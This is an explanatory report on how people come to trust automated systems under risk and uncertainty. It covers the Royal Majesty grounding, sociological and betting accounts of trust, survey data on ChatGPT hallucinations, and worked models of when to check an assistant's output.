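# How people come to trust automated systems under risk and uncertainty

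## Why depending on a machine calls for trust

Trust in automation is the attitude people take towards machines that do part of a job for them, and the name of the research field that studies it. Researchers define an automated system as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, such as an autopilot, a factory controller or a chatbot. In 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might govern how people deal with machines much as it governs how they deal with each other, and researchers have since tested the idea in simulated factories, cockpits and cars.

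A driver on a motorway is about to let her new car steer, brake and keep its distance by itself for the first time. She faces both risk and uncertainty. Risk is a possible loss whose chances one knows or can estimate, as in a bet on a fair coin. If the maker publishes how often the system hands control back to the driver, she can work out roughly how likely that is tonight. Uncertainty means not knowing the chances, or even the possible outcomes. She can't estimate how the car will respond to a lorry lying on its side across two lanes, and the case that matters may be one she has never imagined. Her first use of the system therefore involves mostly uncertainty.

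She is also vulnerable, meaning that she could lose something if the car fails. She could lose a great deal at motorway speed but very little in an empty car park.

If a driver presses the button that lets her car drive itself, she relies on the car. Reliance is behaviour, and it can exist without trust, as trust can without reliance. She might press the button with her foot hovering over the brake, convinced that this is a bad idea. Or she might think the car drives better than she does but keep the wheel because she likes driving. Trustworthiness is a property of the car. It consists of whatever in the sensors, the software and the maker's testing would make trust in the car deserved, and it doesn't depend on whether she ever gets in.

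### The parts of the definition

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a human or a machine, as long as it acts on that person's behalf. This report uses the same definition.

Lee and See found that earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. They resolved the disagreement with a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.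 If trust and reliance were the same, that operator would count as distrustful, and an overworked one who switches on anything that lightens the load would count as trusting. Because they differ, researchers cannot infer trust directly from what people do and have to ask them.

Each of the other parts matters too. Without a goal, the driver is a bystander watching somebody else's car go past. She may have an opinion of it, but Lee and See hold that trust does not arise where one depends on the other for nothing. Without vulnerability, she is in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt her. (Most of the experiments Lee and See reviewed used simplified simulations of real systems, but they note that field studies of autopilots, ships' navigation and process plants also found that trust played a role.) Without uncertainty, she knows what the car will do on every metre of the road and can plan around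 it as she would a timetable. She doesn't need trust if she is certain the car will fail, either, because she'll just drive herself.

Detweiler and Broekens, in *Trust in Online Technology*, add control to this list and put the whole into a formula for how much trust a situation requires:

$$T = G\,(1-C)\,\big((1-A)+(1-B)\big) - T_p$$

Here $G$ is how much the goal matters, $C$ is how much control the person thinks she has over the other party, $A$ and $B$ are the ability and goodwill she thinks it has, and $T_p$ is her general readiness to trust. The version for machines omits $B$, on the grounds that technology strictly has no willingness to help. With made-up values for the driver of $G=1$, $A=0.8$ and $T_p=0.05$, the trust required is $0.2-0.05=0.15$ if she dozes in the back seat with no control. If she keeps her hands on the wheel and $C=0.9$, it is $0.02-0.05$, which is below zero,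 so her general readiness to trust is enough. Close supervision can replace trust, but it uses up the attention that the automation was supposed to free.

The formula deserves little weight. It gives its highest value when ability is zero, but Detweiler and Broekens say that a person certain of the other's inability has no need of trust, so it can apply only when ability is above zero. They tested it with only 26 people, who used versions of a mock investment website that differed in who vouched for the software's past performance and in whether users could undo a decision. Neither difference had a measurable effect. People who thought the software able trusted it more (a correlation of 0.61), but Detweiler and Broekens concede that participants may not have separated trust from trustworthiness when they answered.

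### Too much trust and too little

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system can do, undertrust (which Lee and See call "distrust") is trust that falls short of it, and calibrated trust matches it. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced parallel terms for behaviour. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is rejecting automation that works. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with a ship and undertrust with a set of paper mills.

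The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the antenna cable of the satellite positioning receiver (GPS) worked loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed alone, without allowing for wind or current. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to recognise the switch. It kept the ship on its planned course on the map display while an east-north-easterly wind and sea pushed the ship sideways. At about 22:25 the next evening, the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. No one was injured, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

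The officers' checks were not independent. They plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, using coordinates from the same GPS receiver. They also relied on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed data, the two positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The receiver signalled the fault with a one-second beep and very small letters on a screen in the chart room behind the main console. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, gave the correct position at the grounding site, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking against it.

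On the last evening, the chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 17 miles to the west, but the displays were consistent with his reading and he saw no need to confirm it by eye. The second officer's lookouts then reported red lights, a flashing red light and finally blue and white water ahead, but he took no action. Lee and See put the drift at 24 hours. The NTSB says the fault went undetected for more than 34 hours, which is about the whole time since Bermuda, but the clock times in its report give about 33.5 hours.

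The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have decided they no longer needed a second source of position. Averaged over those years, their trust was probably about right. It went wrong because it did not fall when the system's capability collapsed within an hour of leaving port. Lee and See call the missing quality temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows a system's current capability and not just its long-run capability.

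This may not have been a case of trust. The NTSB blamed "overreliance", which describes what the officers did rather than their attitude, and its statement of probable cause also named poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, noted that the ship's owner had not bought the classroom and simulator training on offer, and that the second officer had learned the system from manuals and from watching colleagues. He also told the captain he had seen a buoy when he had not, perhaps more to save face than because he trusted a screen. Still, the officers' testimony suggested that they thought the GPS was better than any other position instrument aboard, which is evidence about their attitude. The NTSB has since blamed overreliance on an inaccurate electronic chart for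 another cruise ship's contact with a pier in Alaska.

Shoshana Zuboff described the paper mills in her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. Lee and See report that some operators rejected the automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. They also quote an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of its fire, and who said of the computerised plant, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." A review of the book, *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, describes operators who made do with closed-circuit television pictures of the floors they used to walk.

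According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, another review of Zuboff, the new systems made work in those pulp mills cleaner and safer but left some operators dependent on a machine they did not trust. Others, much like the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, came to rely on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a real problem on the floor unless it showed up on their screens.

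Not every doubtful operator undertrusts the machine. The label fits only if the controller was as good as its promoters thought, which Lee and See assume. An operator who could no longer check by sound and smell, and who had not yet seen the controller's record, had reason to doubt it. His trust could be sensible given what he knew and still too low for what the machine could do.

### Before, at and after the first use

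A person's trust changes as she learns more, so it helps to name its stages. The driver's propensity to trust is her general readiness to trust automation, whatever the system. Her initial learned trust is the trust she has formed in this particular car from the dealer, the manual, the brand and a neighbour's stories before using it. Her dynamic learned trust changes with what the car does once she presses the button. The trouble on the *Royal Majesty* came at this last stage, after years of good service, while the mill operators had most of their trouble near the start.

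### Three accounts of trust

Lee and See's definition describes the situation in which people trust, but not what they do when they trust. There are three main accounts of this. Sociologists have treated trust as a way of acting without full knowledge, in which people set aside doubts they cannot remove. Rational-choice theorists treat it as a bet, which people base on the odds as they see them and revise as results come in. Some philosophers and sociologists treat it as a moral expectation, the belief that the other party has an obligation to the person who trusts and will honour it.

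The accounts differ on what the driver can rely on before her first trip. If trust is a bet, she needs odds, and with no experience of her own she must get them from other people's. If trust is a way of acting without knowledge, those odds aren't enough, and she has to act despite what she doesn't know. The accounts also differ on how a failure should affect trust. For someone placing a bet, a bad trip is one more result, and trust should fall in proportion to how informative that result is. For someone with a moral expectation, it matters whether the sensor failed in fog or the maker knew about the fault and kept quiet. Whether a machine can be party to such an expectation is disputed, since, as Lee and See point out, automation has no intentions beyond those its designers built into it.

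With conversational AI, the dispute is about whether users can learn how much to trust it. A bettor can find the right level of trust only if she sees the results, and users often never discover whether a chatbot's answer was right. Mill operators depended on a machine they did not trust, which raises the question of whether trust explains use or people just use what they are given. The accounts also set different standards for well-placed trust. Lee and See accept the betting view as a guide to how much trust a system deserves, but doubt that it describes how trust develops. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had three and a half years of good odds, but the ship would have been saved if they had been ready to doubt again when the lookouts called.

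## Trust as a way of acting without full knowledge

### Between knowing and not knowing

The sociological account of trust starts with Georg Simmel, a professor in Berlin. Simmel (1906), in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, described trust as a hypothesis about someone's future conduct that is sure enough to act on. Someone who knew everything about a business partner would have no need to trust him, and someone who knew nothing about him couldn't. (The English translation mostly says "confidence" where people would now say "trust". Later sociologists gave "confidence" a meaning of its own.)

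The driver has read her new car's manual and knows that a regulator approved the car for sale, but she doesn't know how it will respond to an overturned lorry. Someone who finds an unlabelled machine with a single button in an abandoned factory might press the button out of curiosity. But he has no more reason to expect help from the machine than harm, so he can't trust it.

Simmel held that how much one person needs to know about another depends on the period, the people and the business between them. A merchant who sells grain to a stranger needs to know only whether the stranger can pay. If he takes the same man as a partner, he also needs to know his morals and temperament, because these will affect the firm every day. The same is true of software. A person who asks a chatbot for a synonym needs to know almost nothing about it. If she lets it answer her customers' letters, she needs to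 know what it does when a customer lies or demands a refund that the firm doesn't owe.

Simmel also thought that modern people depend on far more than they can verify. Most scientists build on results they haven't checked, and he compared modern life to an economy that runs on credit. A lie therefore does more damage in a modern society than in a small one, whose members can see for themselves most of what they depend on. The driver hasn't verified the maker's safety tests, and the maker can lie to her about them. A liar in Simmel's sense conceals a true idea that he has, so her car's sensors can't lie to her.

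In a footnote, Simmel set aside another kind of trust, which he called faith. He wrote that people believe in God first and find their proofs afterwards, and that they can have faith in another person in the same way, without evidence and sometimes against it. He thought faith probably occurs in its pure form only in religion, but he suspected that ordinary trust also contains some of it, even when that trust looks exact and well reasoned. The main dispute between the sociological account and the view that trust is a bet is whether ordinary trust does contain this faith.

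### More futures than anyone can check

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann published a short book on trust in 1968, and an English translation followed in 1979. The revised edition, *Trust and Power* (2017), starts from the fact that the future holds many possibilities, only one of which will become the present. A person who tried to prepare for all of them would never act.

Suppose thirty conditions on the driver's trip can each go one of two ways, such as a wet or dry road, or a clean or dirty camera. They combine in more than a billion ways ($2^{30}$). If she tested the car in one combination a minute, day and night, she would need about two thousand years, and she would still miss any conditions she hadn't thought of.

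Luhmann calls this excess of possibilities complexity and holds that trust reduces it by letting people "prune the future so as to measure up to the present". When the driver presses the button, she leaves the overturned lorry out of her plans without proof that it won't be there.

Lee and See argued that trust helps people cope with cognitive complexity by guiding their reliance on an automated system when understanding it in full is impractical. Chatbot users, for example, can't inspect how the system arrived at an answer, and checking every claim would often take longer than doing the work without the chatbot.

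*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM). About two thirds of the 187 respondents who used LLMs said they had come across a hallucination, a statement by such a system that sounds plausible but is false. Even so, only 38% said they always checked what ChatGPT told them, while 51% checked selectively and 11% never did. One respondent reported checking more often when an error would have a greater impact, when they were less able to judge the answer themselves, and when the answer seemed less logical. This is roughly what Luhmann's theory would lead one to expect, since the respondent examines a few possibilities of error and leaves the rest alone.

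The share of people who always check is probably lower than 38%. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their own university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and participants were describing their own good habits. Some who said they verified everything also admitted accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. A survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Ryser and colleagues cite, found that 66% of employees relied on the output of such systems without checking it.

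### What distrust costs

Distrust, like trust, reduces complexity. A driver who expects her car to fail has also settled which future to plan for, so she keeps her hands on the wheel and watches the lane. Luhmann argues that distrust takes more attention than trust. *Trust*, an encyclopedia entry on the social theory of trust (Frederiksen, 2017), explains that trust spares a person the checking, controlling and calculating that mistrust requires.

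How much effort trust saves depends on how hard the checks are. On the *Royal Majesty*, an hourly glance at the separate radio navigation system might have revealed the fault. Luhmann's theory helps explain why the officers stopped looking, since each further check of a receiver that has worked for years seems like a waste, but it doesn't follow that skipping those glances saved them much effort.

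Luhmann also thought that trust survives small disappointments up to a threshold and then suddenly turns into distrust. In a later essay he added that a single event can make trust collapse if people take it as a symbol of something larger, as when they learn that scientists falsified data to publish a spectacular result.

The ChatGPT survey gives this idea some support. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of respondents reported no change, 31% a significant loss, and only 20% a small loss. Some of those who reported a significant loss had apparently never heard of hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. After seeing that one example, one of them wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

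But others described a slow decline, and some of the 49% may have had little trust to lose, since a few respondents said they had been sceptical from the start. The sudden losses can also be explained without a threshold. Someone who learns that a whole class of error exists, and not only that one answer was wrong, could reasonably lose much of her trust at once.

### Familiarity, confidence and trust

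Luhmann (2000, first published 1988), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, distinguished three kinds of expectation. Familiarity covers what people know and take for granted. Confidence is the expectation that things will go well, held without considering alternatives. One of Luhmann's examples is the expectation that cars will not suddenly leave the street and hit people on their Sunday walk. Trust requires a choice that a person will regret if it turns out badly, such as buying a used car or leaving a babysitter alone in the flat.

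The same self-driving car can therefore call for trust from one person and confidence from another. The driver decides to turn on the self-driving system, while a pedestrian on the pavement has made no decision about the car. If it mounts the kerb, he will blame the driver or the maker, not himself for having gone for a walk. Luhmann says that the driver runs a risk and the pedestrian faces a danger. He uses "risk" in an unusual sense, to mean a possible loss that follows from one's own decision, whether or not anyone can estimate its chances.

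Trust, on this definition, also requires that one might lose more than one hopes to gain. Otherwise a person can calculate that the action is worth it. One respondent in the ChatGPT survey wrote that "if it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%" but that the figure fell to 70 or 80% when the answer had to be correct. Luhmann would not call the first attitude trust, because nobody regrets a wrong answer that didn't matter, but he would look for trust in the second. Ryser and colleagues take such answers as a sign that people adjust their trust to the stakes. Alternatively, people may say they trust ChatGPT when they don't care whether it is right, while their opinion of its accuracy is the same in both cases.

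Confidence and trust can turn into each other. Luhmann gives the example of elections, which turn confidence in politicians into something more like trust by offering voters a choice. If voters come to think that voting changes nothing, they go back to simply having confidence or lacking it. A visit to the doctor can likewise be seen as a risky decision or as something one has to do. The distinction also applies to automation at work. A clerk whose employer has replaced the old files with an automated system may or may not have confidence in it, but she didn't choose it.

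A lack of trust and a lack of confidence also have different effects. According to Luhmann, people who lack trust hold back, for example by seeing the doctor late or not investing. People who lack confidence in something they can't avoid carry on and feel alienated. Among Zuboff's paper-mill operators, those who kept working through a computer they did not trust fit the second pattern, while those who rejected it seem to have felt they still had a choice.

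Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence is useful for thinking about overtrust. When the driver first presses the button, she knows that she is making a decision. After a year of uneventful trips she probably won't notice the decision any more, and her trust will have become confidence. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* seem to have reached that point. They were no longer choosing the satellite receiver over an alternative, because no alternative occurred to them, so they had no recent decision to regret. In Luhmann's terms, what the NTSB called overreliance is largely misplaced confidence.

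There is some evidence against Luhmann's picture of trust as a risk that a person decides to take. In an interview study, *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, Frederiksen found that trust and risk were better understood as different ways of seeing other people and handling uncertainty than as parts of one decision. On this view, someone who is weighing up the possible losses is not yet trusting. The study was about trust between people, so the finding may not apply to cars and chatbots. If it does, a driver who trusts her car sees little to weigh up, rather than seeing a risk and accepting it.

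### Systems and the people who represent them

Money is the standard example of system trust, which is trust in an impersonal arrangement rather than in a known person. According to Frederiksen's summary of Simmel's book on money, somebody who accepts a coin relies on the issuing government to guarantee its value and on other people to accept it as payment, without needing to know any of them.

Luhmann thought that people in modern societies lean on systems more and more, because they can no longer be familiar with most of what affects them. A system deals with complexity internally and keeps it out of sight, so that its users only have to consider whether it performs. This describes the driver well. She has no idea how the software tells a shadow from a pothole, and as long as the car stays in its lane she has no need to find out. (In the 1968 book, Luhmann called this attitude system trust.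 By 1988 he held that taking part in large systems such as the economy requires confidence but not trust, since nobody can opt out of them.)

System trust is less stable than familiarity because people know that somebody made the system and could have made it differently, unlike a hill or a river. System trust can also rest on a mistake about which system one is using. One respondent in the ChatGPT survey didn't check its answers, trusting that they came from "valid Google sources". A language model generates text from patterns learned in training and may not have used a search engine at all, so this person was trusting ChatGPT because of Google's reputation.

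The British sociologist Anthony Giddens gave more weight to people than Luhmann did. He wrote about expert systems, meaning the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that modern life depends on, such as medicine or engineering, not the computer programs of the same name. Lay people can't judge this knowledge, but they meet its representatives at what Giddens called access points, such as a doctor's surgery or a government office. As Frederiksen reports the argument, people have faith in the system and trust in the representative, and a doctor who seems reliable reminds patients that there are trustworthy people behind the institution. Luhmann saw less need for this reassurance. For him, system trust is closer to indifference and requires no particular motive.

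Luhmann would expect the driver to stop thinking about the car as soon as it works as it should. Giddens would expect her trust to depend heavily on the salesman who hands over the keys and the mechanic who explains the warning light. Both seem partly right, and the mechanic probably matters most when something has gone wrong and the car's performance alone no longer reassures her.

Chatbots are harder to fit into Giddens's scheme because users meet the system directly, with no representative in between, yet it talks like a representative. Ryser and colleagues cite experiments in which people put more trust in fluent, well-structured answers, whether or not they were accurate, and in answers with references, even fabricated ones. A doctor's calm manner is also weak evidence of competence, but a doctor has passed examinations and can lose her licence. A chatbot's manner has no such backing,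 so this kind of access point can produce trust without giving users any information about the expertise behind it.

### The gap that evidence leaves

In *The Nature of Trust* (2001), the German scholar Guido Möllering took up Simmel's footnote about faith and argued that people's grounds for trust explain much less of their trust than researchers had assumed. Simmel had seen that a "further element" was necessary, and Möllering thought that neither Luhmann nor Giddens had worked it out. Möllering called this element suspension, meaning that a person sets aside remaining doubt without having removed it.

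Möllering's 2006 book *Trust* groups theories of where trust comes from under reason, routine and reflexivity. Reason covers evidence and calculation. Routine covers what people take for granted because everyone around them does. Reflexivity covers trust that people build step by step, by trying things out. In the chapter *The Missing Element*, he says that all three miss what makes trust unique.

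The driver can use reason by reading the maker's figures on how often the system hands back control, routine by noticing that her neighbours all have lane-keeping systems and don't worry about them, and reflexivity by trying the button on an empty road and then on a busier one. Interpreting all this brings her closer to expecting that the car will cope tonight. But none of it covers a case that nobody has imagined, so at some point she stops interpreting and presses the button without being certain.

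Giddens called this moment a leap of faith. He also wrote that people's sense of normality throws a "mantle of trust" over their dealings with the world, which keeps risk out of view. Möllering prefers the term "suspension" to "leap", but he insists that people leap consciously and know what they are doing, even if they don't fully know why.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. According to Frederiksen, Möllering thinks that suspension combines trial and error, a will to believe, and the habit of taking things for granted. People who take something for granted aren't conscious of leaping over anything. The idea of a leap fits the driver's first trip much better than her hundredth, and it hardly fits the case of the *Royal Majesty* at all. Perhaps suspension happens at the start, and routine later makes it unnecessary.

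Suspension need not involve self-deception. Möllering (2008) raises this worry in *Inviting or Avoiding Deception through Trust?*, which asks whether people who live as if they knew the future are deceiving themselves. The driver can act as if there will be no lorry and still buy insurance, wear her seat belt and acknowledge that there might be one. She would be deceiving herself only if she came to believe that there couldn't be one.

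### Why people trust and when they should

An officer who trusts a broken satellite receiver reduces complexity just as effectively as one who trusts a working receiver, because both can stop worrying about the ship's position and get on with the rest of the watch. So Luhmann's theory can explain what people gain from trusting, but not when they should trust.

In Luhmann's defence, Christian Morgner and Michael King, who edited the 2017 edition of his work, say that he describes processes and doesn't offer explanations that researchers could test and refute. But a theory that nobody could refute doesn't explain much about why people trust. Luhmann himself largely dropped the subject. *Trust and society*, an article on his theory, attributes this to the way he rebuilt his general theory of systems, which made it hard to apply to trust, and not to the topic becoming less important.

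Knowing what trust does tells us what people lose without it. Luhmann describes a vicious circle in which people who lack confidence in an economy stop taking chances on it, which gives everyone less reason for confidence. His example is wealthy Brazilians who invested in superfluous apartment buildings for other wealthy Brazilians instead of industry. A standard for good trust that counted only the losses from trusting too much would leave out these losses from undertrust.

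Simmel's example of the merchant also suggests, as a rough standard, that the more of one's life a relationship touches, the more one should know before entering it. The respondent who checks ChatGPT's answers according to how serious an error would be already follows a version of this rule. The rule is a sensible guide to how much to find out, but it doesn't help one decide what to conclude from the findings. For that, the driver needs to know how often cars like hers fail, and the sociological account gives that number no role.

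### Does suspension explain anything?

Two drivers may have read the same manual, heard the same stories and bought the same car, yet only one turns on its automated driving. Möllering can say that this driver suspended her doubts and the other did not, but that seems to be another way of saying that she trusted the car. If "suspension" is the label for whatever the evidence does not account for, it does not explain why only one of them trusted the car.

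Möllering can reply that researchers could test whether the same grounds can leave one person trusting and another not. They could give people identical information about a system and measure how much their trust varies. Frederiksen's interviews suggest that researchers can also study how people manage their remaining doubts. He describes people as compartmentalising risk, which means containing it by both adapting to it and relying on what is familiar. This begins to describe the process that the term "suspension" only names.

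Variation in trust would not be enough to support Möllering's idea of suspension, though. The two drivers may differ in their general propensity to trust machines, which psychologists can measure with a questionnaire, or one may have a child in the back seat. Suspension helps explain trust only if some variation remains after researchers account for people's beliefs about the system, their propensity to trust and what they stand to lose.

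A more basic objection is that every decision short of certainty has a gap in it. An insurance company doesn't know which of its customers will crash, but it sells policies without any leap of faith because it knows roughly how many will. The sociologists can reply that the company faces risk, in the ordinary sense of known chances, while the driver on her first trip faces uncertainty. The American sociologist James Coleman, who treated trust as a bet, thought that people could often estimate the chances by considering what the other party stands to gain or lose. On his view, the driver could start with the car's maker, which would lose a great deal from a publicized crash. This gives her some very rough odds, and if she acts on them, "suspension" is just another word for betting with poor information.

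## Trust as a bet that is updated

### When to place the bet

In Coleman's first example of trust, a Norwegian shipowner rang the London merchant bank Hambros one Friday afternoon and asked for £200,000 within half an hour. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his repaired ship without payment, and a lost weekend would cost him at least £20,000. Without anyone signing anything, the manager telexed a bank in Amsterdam, which confirmed within three minutes that the yard knew it had the money.

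According to Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the manager weighed the same things as someone deciding whether to place a bet. He could lose an amount $L$ or gain an amount $G$, and he thought the shipowner would repay with some probability $p$. The expected gain, $pG$, exceeds the expected loss, $(1-p)L$, when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{G}$$

Coleman repeated this rule in 1990. He held that a rational person who neither seeks nor avoids risk should place trust when the inequality holds and withhold trust when it is reversed. Suppose the shipowner's future business was worth £10,000 to Hambros (an invented figure). Then $L/G$ is 20, and the manager should lend only if he thinks the chance of repayment is above 20/21, or about 95%.

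The manager knew exactly what he could lose but had only a vague idea of what he could gain, and he called the chance of repayment the "one unknown quantity" in his equation. Coleman concluded that people look for information to move their estimate of $p$ well away from the break-even point. A banker who puts the chance at 96% has good reason to make another call before lending, but at 99.9% he can lend without one.

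Coleman stressed that placing trust is an action with consequences, so his "trust" is closer to what this report calls reliance. In 1988, the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as $p$ itself, the subjective probability that someone will act in a way that helps us, or at least doesn't harm us. Under his definition, we trust someone when we consider that probability "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation with him" (quoted in Cohen, 2014, *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*).

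Gambetta's probability is the attitude of trust, and Coleman's rule turns it into a decision about whether to rely on the system. This explains why trust and reliance can differ. $G$ may be large enough that a doubtful driver presses the button anyway, for example if she is exhausted and has no other way home. Another driver may keep the wheel because she likes driving, which makes $G$ negative. Neither driver is being irrational or has to set any doubt aside.

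### What stands behind the odds

The shipowner would probably need a bank again, which gave him a reason to repay. The political theorist Russell Hardin built his account of trust on reasons of this kind. Cook explains in *Trust in Society* that, on this account, one person trusts another to do something when she believes he has reason to take her interests into account, because he cares about her or wants the relationship to continue. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest, since her interest has become part of his. Such trust always concerns something specific. Cook says she might trust someone with her money, her post and her cat, but not with her car or her child.

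A car has no interests that could include the driver's, so she might look instead to its maker, which wants to sell her another car. But the maker's interest is in its customers as a group, and it might leave a rare fault unfixed if a recall would cost more than the lawsuits. A maker also loses only if people notice a failure and blame the maker for it. A crash into an overturned lorry would make the news, while a wrong figure in a chatbot's summary might never be noticed. The driver needs some evidence of the maker's competence as well as its motives, because wanting a car to be safe doesn't make it safe.

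A third party can help. Coleman distinguished an adviser, who loses only his reputation for good judgement if he is wrong, from a guarantor, who loses money. A motoring journalist who recommends the car is an adviser. A maker that agrees to pay for any crash in self-driving mode is a guarantor for its own car. Its promise lowers the driver's $L$, though not by much if the loss is her life. The promise also gives her some evidence about $p$, because a maker that expected many crashes would be unlikely to offer it.

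That evidence matters because signs of trustworthiness can mislead. Cook reports that Michael Bacharach and Gambetta saw the central problem of trust as whether to believe the signs, since untrustworthy people have a motive to imitate them. Any firm can print "safe" in a brochure, but a promise to pay is expensive for a firm with a bad car.

### Checking as a third option

Coleman's rule offers only two choices, trusting the other party or not dealing with them. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that there are usually alternatives, such as insurance or supervision. In his model, an employer either trusts a worker or pays to monitor him, and the worker is more likely to do the agreed work if he is monitored. The decision is simpler with most machines, because monitoring doesn't change how they behave. A lane-keeping system doesn't steer any better when the driver is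 watching, so watching is useful only for catching errors.

Suppose a clerk asks a software assistant to draft a quotation for a customer. A correct draft saves her 60 minutes. A wrong one that reaches the customer costs her 600 minutes. Checking a draft takes 15 minutes and catches every error, and if she finds one she writes the quotation herself. If doing the work herself counts as zero, her expected saving in minutes is

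$$\text{unchecked: } 60p - 600(1-p) = 660p - 600$$

$$\text{checked: } 60p - 15$$

| Chance that the draft is right | Use it unchecked | Check it, then use it | Do the work herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −468 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −270 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 27 | 42 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 53 | 44 | 0 |

She should do the work herself if $p$ is below 0.25, use the assistant and check its drafts if $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.975, and use the drafts unchecked if $p$ is above 0.975. Under Coleman's rule alone, she would trust the assistant from 0.91 upwards, because $L/G$ is 10. Between 0.91 and 0.975, using the draft unchecked is better than not using it at all, but checking it is better still.

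The upper threshold doesn't depend on how much time a correct draft saves. She should stop checking when the chance of an error is smaller than the time a check takes divided by the time she would lose to an error, here 15/600, or 2.5%. If she would lose only 60 minutes to an error, she could stop at $p=0.75$. This is a good reason to check according to how serious a mistake would be, as some ChatGPT users in Ryser and colleagues' survey said they did.

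The result depends on how well she checks the draft. If she misses one error in five, the point at which the assistant becomes worth using rises from 0.25 to 0.75, because some mistakes now get past her and each one loses her 600 minutes. The upper threshold barely moves, from 0.975 to 0.969. The result also depends on how accurate her own work is. If she makes a mistake in one quotation in twenty, with the same loss of 600 minutes, an unchecked draft beats her own work once $p$ exceeds 0.86.

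### Learning the odds from results

James also objects that Coleman's rule leaves $p$ unexplained. If people trust when they think the chance is high enough, a theory of trust needs to explain how they estimate that chance. For a machine that someone uses repeatedly, the natural answer is that she learns it from results.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned this answer into a model. They represent a person's trust after task $i$ by a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, fix its shape, and the model's prediction of the person's trust is its mean:

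$$\hat t_i = \frac{a_i}{a_i + b_i}$$

Each time the machine succeeds, only $a$ rises, by a weight $w_s$, and each time it fails, only $b$ rises, by a weight $w_f$.

Suppose the clerk starts with $a=8$ and $b=2$, and a success has weight 1 and a failure weight 4. (These numbers are illustrative, but Guo and Yang found that failures weighed more than successes for most of the people they studied.) Her trust starts at 8/10, or 0.80. After five good drafts it is 13/15, or 0.87. One bad draft then adds 4 to $b$, and trust falls to 13/19, or 0.68. It takes 26 more good drafts to bring her trust back to 0.87, or 39/45.

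Some of this lopsidedness comes from the averaging rather than the heavy weight on failure. Even with equal weights of 1, a bad draft at the same point would cut trust by about six times as much as a good draft would raise it, and the clerk would need seven good drafts to recover. When $a$ is much larger than $b$, she already expects success, so another one changes her trust little. When trust is low, a success can move it more than a failure does, as it does from $a=2$ and $b=8$, even with the 1-to-4 weights.

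The starting values represent trust before contact. The model needs them because the clerk must decide whether to check the first draft before she has seen any results. Their ratio gives the level of trust, and their sum gives how firmly it is held. A clerk who starts at $a=80$ and $b=20$ also has trust of 0.80, but after the same five successes and one failure her trust falls only to 0.78, while her colleague's falls to 0.68.

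The model uses only the mean as its prediction, so both clerks start with the same figure, but the distribution is bunched more tightly around it for the clerk with the firmer expectation. Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Trust as Extended Control*, treat firmness as part of trust. They describe trust as a sense of virtual control over a machine, which consists in precise beliefs about how it will respond to what one does. On their account, the clerk with the firmer expectation should count as trusting more.

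### Does the learner end up in the right place?

If a machine's reliability $r$ stays constant, trust in the model settles down in the long run at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

With equal weights this is $r$. The model is then the textbook method for estimating an unknown probability from a series of results, and the person's trust ends up calibrated. With weights of 1 and 4, however, the person's trust in an assistant that is right 90% of the time is only 0.69. If the clerk used her trust as $p$ in the checking example, she would keep checking until the assistant was right more than 156 times out of 157, whereas the correct threshold was 39 out of 40.

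On the betting account this looks like a mistake. The 600 minutes lost to an error are already in $L$, so someone who also counts each error four times when she estimates $p$ counts the loss twice. But she may have good reasons for the heavier weight. If she notices only about one error in four, counting each one four times brings her estimate close to the truth. A failure may also mean that the assistant has changed, perhaps after an update, in which case its old successes are out of date.

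The model can't represent such a change, because Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability is constant. Suppose an assistant has produced 1,000 good drafts, which puts the clerk at $a=1008$ and $b=2$, and then starts getting every draft wrong. Her trust would fall below one half only after 252 bad drafts, which is longer than any real clerk would wait. This is an extreme version of the *Royal Majesty*'s problem, in which years of good service carried more weight than the receiver's current state. A bettor who expects machines to change should give results less weight as they age.

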